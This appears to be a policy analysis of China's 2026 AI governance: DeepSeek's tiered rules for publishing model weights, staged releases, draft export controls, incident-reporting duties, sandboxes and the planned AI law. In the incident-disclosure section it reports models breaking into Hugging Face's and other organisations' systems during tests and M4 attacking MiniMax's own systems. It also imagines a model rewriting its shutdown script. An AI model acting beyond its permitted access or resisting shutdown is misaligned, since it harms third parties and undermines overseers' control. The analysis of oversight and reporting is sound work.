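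| Risk area | Heron | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 74 | 70 | 88 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 52 | 60 | 79 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 81 | 69 | 80 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 58 | 63 | L1 |

Heron's average score is 63, slightly below the open model's 64. If DeepSeek graded models by their averages, Heron would be L1 and the company could publish it after an ordinary assessment. Grading each area separately shows that Heron is unusually persuasive.

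DeepSeek might still offer Heron through its chatbot and API, where it could limit how many messages one customer generates, watch for coordinated propaganda and close suspicious accounts. None of these measures would work on downloaded copies, so DeepSeek would need to show a safety margin without them before publishing the weights. If it couldn't, it might retrain the model to be less manipulative. If the manipulation score then fell to 72, Heron would be L2 in that area and the committee could approve publication, perhaps with a few research groups receiving the weights first.

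Suppose that before the committee meets, a competitor publishes an open model that scores 76 for cyberattacks. Heron drops from L2 to L1 in that area, although Heron itself has not changed. A reasonable argument for this is that criminals could already download the competitor's more capable model, so Heron would give them little extra help.

But if every developer reasoned this way, the limit would keep rising. One company would publish a slightly more dangerous model after a careful review, and the others could then match it with less scrutiny. As the leading closed models improve, a model would also have to be more capable to reach the L3 tier. The red lines are supposed to stay fixed, but DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. DeepSeek's promise to record cumulative contributions may help if it adds up the effects of other companies' models as well as its own.

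The comparison can also produce an overly cautious result. DeepSeek can test a competitor's closed model only through an API, where filters may hide some of its capabilities. The closed model would then look weaker than it is, and DeepSeek might put its own model in a higher tier than necessary.

### Partial and staged releases elsewhere

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights 12 days later, on 4 November. Based on the hacking scores that The Next Web reported, removing cyberattack material from the training data reduced the model's gain over the previous Kimi by only about a sixth.

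Unlike a filter on Moonshot's servers, this kind of safeguard still works after someone downloads the model. But a skilled user could train the published model on similar material again. This takes expertise and computing power, so the safeguard probably hinders amateurs more than well-funded groups.

K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model on one independent index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If it also led in any of DeepSeek's risk areas, Moonshot would have raised the limit for DeepSeek's L1 tier by publishing the model.

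The 12-day gap gave Moonshot a chance to see how customers used the model before giving up control of it. It is unclear whether the company used the time this way or waited for other reasons. Twelve days might be enough to discover that a safeguard is easy to get around, but it is a short time for outside specialists to study biological risks.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, restricted some abilities in the public version of M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, and planned to offer them separately to a small number of approved Chinese research institutions. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported that M4 had found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software during testing. It had also attacked MiniMax's own systems, which led the company to strengthen them. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages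 by September, according to AI Safety in China.

MiniMax's approach lets some researchers use abilities that would be risky to give everyone. But if researchers receive a separate set of weights, MiniMax has to trust each institution to protect them, since one leak would make the weights public. Giving researchers access through MiniMax's own servers would be safer but would make some kinds of research harder.

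Alibaba launched its strongest recent model, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November 2026 without publishing the weights, and claimed that it rivalled models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). Alibaba can therefore change Qwen4-Max's safeguards or withdraw the model, which it can't do with the many Qwen models it has already published. It also has a commercial reason to keep the model closed, because customers have to pay Alibaba to use it.

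In its article on DeepSeek's policy, 观察者网 reported that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced steps to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, because of the risks of publishing weights. This commitment is narrower than DeepSeek's, as it covers one area of risk, and 观察者网 does not mention tiers, a committee or conditions under which Alibaba would refuse to publish a model.

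### The draft export controls

In a separate proposal, China's commerce ministry published a draft list on 16 October 2026 of 23 AI technologies that would need an export licence, including those for models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

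The draft would cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad, but would not cover foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or an API. If Qwen4-Max were on the list, Alibaba could sell a company in Singapore access to a copy running in China, but might need a licence to install a copy in a Singapore data centre. Running the model in China keeps the weights there and lets Alibaba cut off the customer, while weights installed in Singapore would be beyond the reach of Chinese officials.

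Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or papers, would be exempt. This would cover the models DeepSeek and Moonshot have already published, but it could not cover the first release of a new one. That is presumably why the ministry also proposed simpler licensing for open-source exports. A developer would get a licence for a listed technology before publishing the weights, and anyone could then share them freely.

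The term "open source" leaves some room for dispute. *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次* (2025), a policy brief available on a commerce ministry server, describes the definition adopted in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, an international group that sets standards for open-source software. That definition requires complete code, published parameters and openness about the training data. Most developers of "open" models publish the weights but not the training data, so under a strict reading they would not qualify for the simpler licence. The ministry probably means the looser everyday sense, which the same brief uses for DeepSeek, but the final text should make this clear.

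Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This is probably the registration that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed by the end of October, which is good evidence that officials are not using the controls to stop open releases altogether. AI Safety in China reached the same conclusion in a headline, calling the controls "not the end of open weight".

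Export licensing could improve safety if officials asked for test results before approving a release. But it is usually meant to control which technology foreigners can get. If Moonshot published a model only on a Chinese website and foreigners could not download it, export rules might not apply, but a criminal in Shanghai could still misuse the model. A safety standard would need to apply to publication itself, wherever the users are.

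### Why the government favours openness

Wang said at the November press conference that China would keep encouraging the open development of AI during the Five-Year Plan, Phoenix reported. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping had called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and had also asked for "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both openness and security and has not yet decided how to balance them.

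The economic argument for open models is that a hospital or factory that downloads one pays for computing power but not for the model, and can keep its data in the building. For this reason, the 2025 policy brief recommended using open models to spread AI more widely and equally. DeepSeek adds that outsiders can inspect an open model's behaviour, and that people who defend computer systems can run it and use it to build new safety tools.

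Chinese developers have also benefited from models that other companies released openly. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many initially built their models on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta.

Openness may also serve China's interests abroad. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares it with Huawei's expansion in telecommunications, arguing that China gives the weights away, sells the products around them and profits from the dependence that follows. This describes Alibaba better than DeepSeek, because Alibaba has a large cloud business. The dependence has limits, since customers who already have the weights can run them on another company's computers and keep using them if relations with China worsen.

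#### The download figures

Supporters of openness often cite downloads as evidence that the policy works. Phoenix reported that Chinese open models made up 17.1 per cent of global downloads in the past year, passing the American share of 15.8 per cent for the first time. It took the figures from the Chinese news service Cailian Press, which credited researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

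The original appears to be *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. If so, the "past year" in Phoenix's November 2026 article ended more than a year before the article was published. The figures are good evidence that China had overtaken the United States by 2025, but they do not cover K3.1 Pro or any other model from 2026.

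Downloads are also a rough measure of use. Automated systems may download the same file thousands of times, while a company that downloads a model once may use it to serve a million customers. The two shares add up to about a third of the total, so most downloads were of models that the researchers did not attribute to either country's developers.

### The case for tighter release

The main argument for caution is that publication is irreversible. If DeepSeek published a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, it could not undo that help later, whereas waiting three months to publish a model that turns out to be safe would only delay users by three months. This difference matters more as models improve, and the results from Kimi and M4 show that hacking ability can rise sharply from one model to the next.

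People who favour openness can argue that holding back one model achieves little when criminals can use another. This argument is strong for models well below the best open ones, and DeepSeek's L1 tier reflects it. It is much weaker for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, even if closed models already have that ability, because the developers of closed models can monitor and block users.

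Delaying publication can also help defenders, even if the developer eventually publishes the weights. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer could first give it to the people who maintain that software, so that they have some time to repair the flaws before everyone else could use the model to find them.

Some people at the companies already accept part of this argument, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek, who co-wrote an article calling for more caution with the most advanced open models. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Ma that the recent restrictions amounted to "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" and that companies were not abandoning open source. That description seems fair so far, but the companies chose these limits themselves, and Liu doubted whether they would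 keep to them when safety conflicted with commercial interests.

### Release decisions a binding standard could change

A binding standard would first have to treat publishing weights as a release, separate from offering a service. Filing applies to services for the Chinese public, so a developer that published a model without offering a chatbot might never have to show the model to the CAC. A standard could require every developer of highly capable models to test the weights without server-side filters before publishing them. DeepSeek already has such a rule, but a common test would let regulators compare its results with Moonshot's and Alibaba's.

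The biggest change for DeepSeek would be letting someone outside the company review its L3 decisions. A regulator could ask to see the safety-margin analysis or require an independent laboratory to repeat the most important tests. This would delay some releases, and the reviewers would need skills that ordinary chatbot filing doesn't require. Limiting the review to highest-tier models would keep the number of cases small.

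Regulators could also use fixed limits instead of a moving comparison between models, so that one company's risky release would not loosen the rules for everyone else. Those limits would be difficult to choose, so a cautious compromise would be to require a red-line analysis for every very capable model, including those that DeepSeek's policy would put in L1.

For Moonshot, a standard might set a minimum period between launching a hosted model and publishing its weights. A longer wait would help most if outside testers had access during it and Moonshot had to respond to their findings. For MiniMax, a standard could specify which institutions may receive restricted abilities and how they must protect them.

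None of these rules would affect Qwen4-Max while it stays closed, though they might influence whether Alibaba ever opens it. If publishing weights required months of extra testing and selling access did not, Alibaba would have another reason to keep its best models closed. A strict standard could therefore make Chinese AI less open even without a ban. To avoid this, regulators would have to set serious requirements for closed models too.

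The rules would be easiest to enforce at the few places through which models pass. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A Chinese standard could treat websites that distribute models as chokepoints. Alibaba runs one of the largest such sites in China, ModelScope, and the government could require the company to check for test results before hosting a very capable new model.

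In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a ban on open weights is feasible. China could probably stop its own companies from publishing new models, because it knows who they are and can punish them. But it could not remove copies of K3.1 Pro from computers in other countries, or stop a foreign developer from modifying a copy and publishing the result.

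## Incident disclosure, trial schemes and periodic review

Along with the new standards, Wang promised four measures. Developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, Phoenix reported. The government would also offer transition periods with guidance, set up sandboxes for particular industries, and regularly review the rules to revise outdated provisions. Disclosure would give the three companies more work, while the other three measures are supposed to make compliance easier.

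Phoenix uses the word 主动 (*zhudong*), "on their own initiative", to describe how companies should disclose. This could mean a legal duty to disclose without waiting for an inspector, or only encouragement to be open. China already has binding reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents and software flaws, but they cover few of the events that worry AI safety researchers most.

### Reporting duties already in force

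Since 1 November 2025, anyone who runs a network or provides services through one in China has had to report serious cybersecurity incidents. In its official Q&A on the rules, the CAC defined an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a human mistake, a software defect or a natural disaster.

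Software flaws come under separate rules that MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in July 2021 (Duan and Xie, 2021, *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). A flaw is reportable even if nobody has exploited it.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | Serious incident | The agency that protects that infrastructure, and the police | 1 hour |
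| Central government body | Serious incident | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| Any other network operator | Serious incident | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |
| Maker of a hardware or software product | Security flaw | MIIT's vulnerability database | 2 days |

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would normally have four hours to report an incident. Some of Alibaba's cloud customers may run critical infrastructure and have only one hour. The rules require operators' contracts to oblige outside technical providers to tell them about incidents, so Alibaba's cloud business probably has to warn such customers very quickly.

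The reporting duty applies only to incidents in the top three of four severity levels. A leak of more than a million people's personal information meets the threshold, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists leaks affecting at least 100 million people and direct losses above 100 million yuan (about US$14 million) among the top-level incidents.

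A DeepSeek leak shows how hard the threshold can be to apply. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz told the company. The incident rules did not exist yet, but even under them DeepSeek might not have had to report the leak, because a million lines of logs can come from far fewer than a million people.

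A company's first report must describe the affected system, the damage and the company's response. If the company does not yet know the cause, it can add it within 24 hours. It must send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident, according to China Law Library's English translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. A company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may escape punishment. Penalties are heavier if hiding an incident causes great harm. These rules give companies a sensible incentive to report, since the regulator would otherwise learn mainly about incidents that companies failed to hide.

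MIIT passes reports of software flaws to other bodies, including the national internet emergency centre, as SESEC explains. In late 2021 an Alibaba cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free software component used worldwide, and told the foundation that maintains it. MIIT suspended Alibaba's cloud company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

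AI products have ordinary software flaws. On 2 April 2026 another national database reported a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). The reporting system is less suited to a model's dangerous behaviour. MIIT asks for the faulty product's name and version and the flaw's technical features, but a tendency to deceive testers may have no identifiable faulty code and no quick fix.

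### The Hugging Face break-in and the gap it exposed

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers without authorisation during a test. Anthropic then found three cases, among more than 141,000 evaluations, in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems through weak passwords and other means. Phoenix, which took its account of the OpenAI case from the Associated Press, presented these incidents as the reason for China's timing. Wang cited the year's incidents, without naming any, to argue that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone.

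Suppose an unreleased version of Kimi did the same thing to a Chinese web-hosting company. The hosting company would have to report the break-in within four hours if the damage were serious enough. It is less clear whether Moonshot would have to report anything to the CAC, because its own network would be unharmed and the Interim Measures exempt models that a company has not offered to the public. The incident rules require operators to report suspected crimes to the police, but Moonshot's lawyers might disagree about whether a crime had occurred if no person had told Kimi to break in. If the hosting company never noticed the break-in, the authorities might not hear about it, even though Moonshot would have the best evidence of what had happened.

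The table applies the two existing sets of rules to other cases. The answers are inferences from the wording of the rules.

| Event | Incident rules | Vulnerability rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal the personal data of two million Kimi users | Moonshot reports within four hours | Apply if a flaw in a product let the hackers in |
| A bug in Alibaba's software could expose customers' files, but nobody has used it | Probably no report | Alibaba reports within two days |
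| A DeepSeek model tries to rewrite its shutdown script in a laboratory test | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Tests show that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen | No report | No report |
| A criminal uses downloaded DeepSeek weights to attack a bank | The bank reports; DeepSeek probably does not | Apply only if the attack reveals a product flaw |

TC260's practice guide of September 2025 tries to adapt incident response to AI. It covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grades incidents on four levels, according to AI Safety in China. Under the guide, companies should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models, and notify regulators of significant incidents. If necessary, they should suspend a service or retrain the model. But the guide does not mention loss of control, and its examples of cyberattacks are attacks on AI systems. It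 has no obvious category for a model that does the hacking itself, though a chatbot that explains hacking techniques would count as a content incident.

CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, acknowledged the broader problem in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), writing that traditional security management is hard to adapt to AI and that AI is harder to test. A new disclosure rule could fill the gap by requiring developers to report serious cases of dangerous behaviour in tests as well as damage outside the laboratory. The threshold for reporting would need to be fairly high, because safety teams deliberately provoke bad behaviour every day and a regulator could do little with thousands of routine test failures.

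The Claude cases show that a disclosure rule would also depend on developers being required to look for incidents. Three cases in 141,000 evaluations is about one in 47,000, so a developer that checked only a small sample of its test records would probably have missed them all. If Moonshot checked its records that way, it could truthfully say that it had nothing to report. A useful rule would require developers to keep records of risky tests and search them for unauthorised actions.

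The rule would also have to specify who receives the information. A public report would help other developers avoid the same mistake, but it could show attackers how to exploit an unfixed flaw. A sensible arrangement would be to send the details to the regulator at once and publish a summary once the flaw is fixed. The leniency in the incident rules should apply here too, because a developer that expected punishment for every bad test result would have a reason to test less.

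### The incident channel with the United States

The presidents of China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting planned for November. According to Phoenix, they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments had last held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working or published results from a November meeting.

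Such a channel could be useful soon after an attack, when it may be unclear whether a foreign government ordered it or an AI model acted without instructions. If a Chinese model broke into an American hospital's network during a test, a quick explanation from Beijing might prevent Washington from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. American officials would need a reason to believe the explanation, so the channel would work better if China could share test records.

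China's own rules could limit what it shares with other countries. Beijing can only pass on what it knows, and developers have no clear duty to report many of these events. The 2021 rules also forbid sharing undisclosed vulnerabilities with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If Moonshot found a flaw in an American company's software, it could tell that company but not warn the company's foreign customers. For countries to coordinate on reporting vulnerabilities, as Wang urges, China would therefore need an exception to this ban or a government office that shares the information itself.

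### Transition periods

Wang presented transition periods and guidance as ways to reduce the compliance burden. Chinese regulators have usually given companies some time to prepare, but often not much. The vulnerability rules and the incident rules each took effect about seven weeks after the authorities issued them. Companies had about a month in 2023 to prepare for the Interim Measures and almost six months in 2025 to prepare for the labelling rules, which required changes to many products.

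The formal period can understate how much warning companies get. The CAC published a draft of the incident rules in December 2023 and adopted the final version in September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*. A company that followed the consultation had 21 months' notice of the general idea. But it could not safely build its procedures around the draft, because the deadline for reporting serious incidents later changed from one hour to four for most operators.

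How long companies should get to comply with the life-cycle rules would depend on the duty. Alibaba could add a new warning to its chatbot within days, but recording the origin of all training data might take a year, and might be impossible for a model it had already trained. Regulators could limit that requirement to models whose training starts after a certain date. They would also have to decide how to treat weights that DeepSeek published before the rules existed.

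Developers may need guidance as much as time. If a standard required them to test for loss of control, Moonshot would need to know which tests count and how to report the results. Without this information, it could spend most of the transition period waiting for the regulator to explain the rule.

### Sandboxes and triggered supervision

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under relaxed rules while officials supervise the trial. In its chapter on emerging industries, the 15th Five-Year Plan calls on the government to "explore" sandboxes and "triggered" supervision as part of easing market entry for new kinds of business. A later passage on AI calls for risk management throughout the life cycle, with monitoring, early warnings and emergency response.

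The plan does not define "triggered supervision". In Chinese policy the term usually means that officials leave a new business mostly alone until a particular event, such as a serious complaint, prompts them to act. Findings from the monitoring described in the AI passage could also prompt them to act, though the plan does not link the two.

Guangzhou, in southern China, has a sandbox that works roughly this way. Yang Jinhui described it in *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒* (2026), a commentary for the Economic Daily. The city automatically enrols "one-person companies" (businesses with a single founder), usually for a year. Officials inspect them on site only to investigate a complaint, carry out a special inspection campaign or follow up a lead, and do not penalise a first breach.

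The automatic enrolment saves a tiny company the cost of an application, but officials may know little about the product before something goes wrong. Yizhuang, a development zone in Beijing, is more cautious with AI-generated performers. It checks a company's credit record and the safety of its technology, requires a trial plan and supervises the trial throughout. Yang reports no results for either scheme, so it is hard to judge which works better.

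None of the three companies is small enough for Guangzhou's scheme, though a one-person company could build an app on Kimi or Qwen and join. The city cannot waive national law, so if the app needed registration with the cyberspace office, it would still need it in the sandbox, and a customer harmed by the app could still sue. The leniency for first breaches is also limited, because the national Administrative Penalty Law lets officials forgive a first breach only if the harm is minor and the company corrects the breach promptly.

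An industry sandbox could offer the three companies more. Suppose Alibaba wanted to test a Qwen agent that decides which patients a hospital should see first. Health officials could let one hospital use the agent for six months with a nurse checking every decision. Alibaba would get evidence from real patients and early advice from the regulator, and might avoid preparing a full application for a product that didn't work. Alibaba should still be liable if the agent injured someone or leaked medical records. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, companies in a sandbox that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines but remain liable for damage to others.

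China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, has run a sandbox for financial technology since the end of 2019, starting in Beijing. National ministries could likewise organise trials by industry for AI in medicine or transport. This would help with Yang's main complaint, that a company may have to repeat in one province a trial it has already passed in another. Yang wants common national rules for entering, running and leaving a sandbox, with results that every province accepts. But if trials were organised by industry, an agent that books and pays for medical appointments might need approval from both health and financial regulators.

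Yang begins with the AI models that escaped from tests, which risks confusing two meanings of "sandbox". To engineers, a sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to stop a program from reaching other systems. A stronger one might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes rules for a company, would not have. CAICT has published an industry standard for the engineering kind of sandbox for agents, covering isolation and permissions among other things. A regulator could require a company to meet that standard before joining a regulatory sandbox.

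Both methods suit products that a company can withdraw. If the hospital agent made dangerous mistakes, Alibaba could switch it off and the nurse could take over. But a company that publishes a very capable model's weights cannot recall them, so neither method suits that kind of release.

### How China reviews and revises its rules

Wang didn't say how often the planned reviews would happen, who would conduct them or how reviewers would decide that a provision is outdated. Under existing law, the legislature's committees may evaluate a law after it takes effect, and ministries may evaluate their own rules, but they generally don't have to. The Standardization Law generally requires a review of standards at least every five years. This is too slow for AI, given that OpenAI released ChatGPT only four years ago. TC260's yearly updates of its safety framework are a better model.

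Changing a rule after a review requires a separate amendment. The CAC and its partner agencies can amend a departmental rule themselves, but only the legislature can amend a law. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, and the CAC published the first proposal to amend it in September 2022. The Standing Committee passed the revision more than three years later, on 28 October 2025. Besides adding the AI article, the revision tied the law's personal data provisions more closely to the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, as JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, explains. Both took effect after the original Cybersecurity Law, so companies had worked for years with laws that did not fit together well.

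Departmental rules can change faster. In September 2022 the CAC began requiring security assessments for many transfers of data abroad, and companies complained about the cost and delay. In March 2024 it exempted many smaller and routine transfers. Correcting the overly broad rule took about a year and a half, which is reasonably quick for a national regulator. Companies bore the costs in the meantime, and some presumably paid for assessments that the exemptions would have spared them.

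Regular reviews could bring such corrections sooner. If a required test turned out to measure nothing useful, DeepSeek could show the evidence at the next review and stop running it. Reviews could also tighten the rules, for instance by adding a test after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that AI legislation has to balance stability and flexibility, and should leave some room for trial and error above a minimum level of safety.

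Stability matters most for investments that take years to pay off. A developer may replace a model within months, so it can cope with yearly changes to the tests, but a data centre lasts much longer. If Alibaba chose its chips and buildings to suit one set of rules and the government changed those rules two years later, it might have to replace expensive equipment early. That risk could lead it to invest less or wait for the next review, which would work against the aim of increasing computing power.

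The government could reduce this problem by reviewing different provisions at different intervals. It could update technical tests every year and leave the rules on data rights or computing centres alone for longer, unless a serious danger appeared. Publishing the review dates and criteria in advance would also help, because a company can plan for a review in 2028 more easily than for one that might come at any time.

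### What compliance costs a large or a small developer

Caixin reported in October 2026 that companies had already complained about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on smaller firms. The incident rules apply to all network operators in China, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025), and some compliance costs vary little with company size.

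The four-hour deadline gives a rough idea of this fixed cost. A serious incident can happen at any hour, so a company always needs someone available who can recognise it and contact the regulator. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people once holidays and illness are included. Five people would be about 1.7 per cent of the workforce at a developer with 300 employees, but less than 0.005 per cent at Alibaba, which has more than 100,000. This estimate is inferred from the deadline rather than measured, and a small company could save money by putting engineers on call or hiring an outside security firm.

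Alibaba also has lawyers, security teams and experience with regulators from its shopping and cloud businesses, and it helped draft TC260's guidance. DeepSeek and Moonshot would probably spend more on compliance relative to their size, and the work could take engineers away from building models.

Alibaba's total costs would probably still be larger because it runs more kinds of service, answers to more regulators and has many more customers to warn when something goes wrong. A change that requires a few weeks' work on Kimi might affect dozens of Alibaba's products. If departments recognised one another's findings, as Wang suggested, Alibaba could save the most money, while the two smaller companies might save a larger share of their costs.

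The number of employees is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's model is. DeepSeek has shown that a few hundred people can build a model that rivals those of much larger companies. Although exempting small companies would be a simple way to lower their costs, the government could instead give them free testing tools and simpler forms, and base the strictest duties on what a model can do.

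## The national AI law

The comprehensive AI law could contain many of the duties and exemptions that officials and experts have discussed. The State Council first promised the law in 2023, dropped the name in 2025, and began promising to speed it up in 2026. It has not published a draft. Four groups of scholars have written their own versions, and several cities and provinces are preparing local AI laws that may influence the national one.

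### What officials have promised since 2023

In May 2023, the State Council "quietly announced" that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, a collection of expert comments. Officials have raised the subject every year since, in slightly different words.

| Date | Who | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council, annual plans | Prepare a draft "AI Law" for the Standing Committee |
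| May 2025 | State Council, annual plan | Advance legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI |
| March 2026 | He Rong, justice minister | Speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields |
| 11 May 2026 | State Council, annual plan | Speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI |
| 11 May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee, annual plan | Have a bill researched and drafted, and review it if circumstances allow |
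| 31 July 2026 | Jiang Yi, NDRC spokesman | Speed up work on an AI law |
| 3 November 2026 | Wang Ruomeng, NDRC | Speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation |

The 2025 wording no longer mentioned a draft law, which looked like a retreat. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), disagreed in two newspaper essays summarised by AI Safety in China, arguing that the government now wanted to update the whole legal system. It could, for example, revise the Road Traffic Safety Law to cover assisted driving, and pass small, targeted regulations while building towards a comprehensive law. The State Council's two-track plan for 2026 fits this reading fairly well.

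The two plans of 11 May, which Legal Daily quotes, differ in urgency. The State Council promised to speed up work on AI legislation. The Standing Committee told "relevant parties" to hurry with research and drafting but did not commit to reviewing the result. Zhi Zhenfeng, the legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), described AI as a preparatory item on the Standing Committee's list. The committee could therefore keep to its plan without reviewing an AI bill in 2026.

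Wang's November statement closely follows both tracks of the State Council's plan. It mainly adds the word "basic", life-cycle standards and ethical norms. President Xi had already called for ethical guidelines in April 2025, when he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, that China should move faster on them and on AI laws, policies and rules for applications, according to AI Safety in China.

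So the legislative part of the November announcement was almost six months old. It is weak evidence of a new decision to regulate DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, but it suggests the government had not lost interest in the law since May. Jiang's July statement also drew on older language. He promised a system for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, according to IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), and Xi had asked for the same three things in April 2025.

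### From draft to statute

The Standing Committee's plan does not name the drafters. He Rong's promise, which Caixin reported, and the vice-minister's confirmation in May suggest that the Ministry of Justice is doing at least some of the drafting. The NDRC, the CAC and MIIT will all want to influence the draft, because the law could change their powers.

Under the usual procedure, the drafters consult other ministries, companies and experts, and the State Council approves the text and sends it to the Standing Committee. The committee's leaders decide whether to put it on the agenda. Members normally discuss a bill at three sessions before voting, though two can be enough if they largely agree. The committee also publishes the draft for public comment, generally for at least 30 days. A majority of all members must vote for the bill, and the president then signs an order to promulgate it. If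 disagreements hold up a bill for two years, the committee's leaders can end its consideration.

The Private Economy Promotion Law shows how quickly China can pass a law. The Ministry of Justice and the NDRC published a draft in October 2024. The Standing Committee discussed it in December and February and passed it at the end of April 2025, about four months after the first discussion. The Personal Information Protection Law took ten months, from October 2020 to August 2021. An AI law would probably take closer to ten months, since it raises harder technical questions and affects more ministries.

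The AI bill is still at the research and drafting stage, and no official has announced a date for the first discussion. If the Standing Committee follows its normal procedure, the three companies should have several months' warning between the first discussion and the vote, and possibly a transition period after that.

### The scholars' drafts

The scholars' drafts are useful because they show how Chinese lawyers would turn general promises into duties, and because the official drafters have probably read them. None of these drafts is the official bill, and the government can ignore them all.

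| Drafting group | Version | Length | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASS | 3.0, March 2025 | About 30 pages | Licences for high-risk uses |
| CUPL and others | March 2024 | About 30 pages | Extra attention to "critical AI" |
| Nanjing University | 1.0, April 2026 | 13 pages | General principles, with details left to later rules |
| Zhejiang University | 2.0, November 2026 | 99 articles in version 1.0 | Version 2.0 adds detailed proposals on agents |

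Zhejiang University presented its first version on 24 September 2026, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). That version got wider press coverage in October, and the second version followed on 7 November, four days after Wang spoke.

#### Duties for powerful models

The CASS and CUPL drafts both set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The CUPL draft's rule would very likely cover Moonshot, whose largest Kimi models have at least a trillion parameters. The rule would be easy to apply, because a developer knows how big a model will be before training starts. But size is a poor measure of danger. A future model no larger than Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 27 billion parameters, could be better at hacking than today's biggest models.

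The Nanjing draft covers both the uses of AI and its capabilities. AI Safety in China reports that Article 26 treats uses in healthcare, finance, education and the courts, among others, as high-risk. A hospital's use of a DeepSeek model to help choose treatments would therefore be high-risk, but a novelist could use the same model at home without triggering the rule. DeepSeek's public chatbot might qualify because the article also covers systems whose capacity for large-scale dissemination or "social mobilization" could cause systemic risk.

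The Nanjing draft gives developers, providers, deployers and users different duties, so DeepSeek would not be responsible for everything the hospital did. However, the 13-page draft does not specify which tests DeepSeek would have to run. Ministries would have to decide that later, and the company's costs would depend mostly on those decisions.

Article 70 of the CASS group's draft would protect whistleblowers. If a Moonshot employee saw a manager distort the results of a safety test, the employee could report it through a dedicated government channel, and the company could not retaliate. This would help expose dangerous test results that a company preferred to keep quiet, which existing incident rules mostly don't cover.

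#### Licences

CASS has kept a licensing system for high-risk applications in all its versions, which means that a company must get the government's permission before it acts. The first version required a licence for products on a "negative list" and only a filing for the rest. The effect on the three companies would depend on who wrote the list and how often they updated it. A list that named "medical diagnosis" would mainly affect hospitals and their suppliers, while one that named "models above a certain capability" would require DeepSeek to ask permission for its most important releases.

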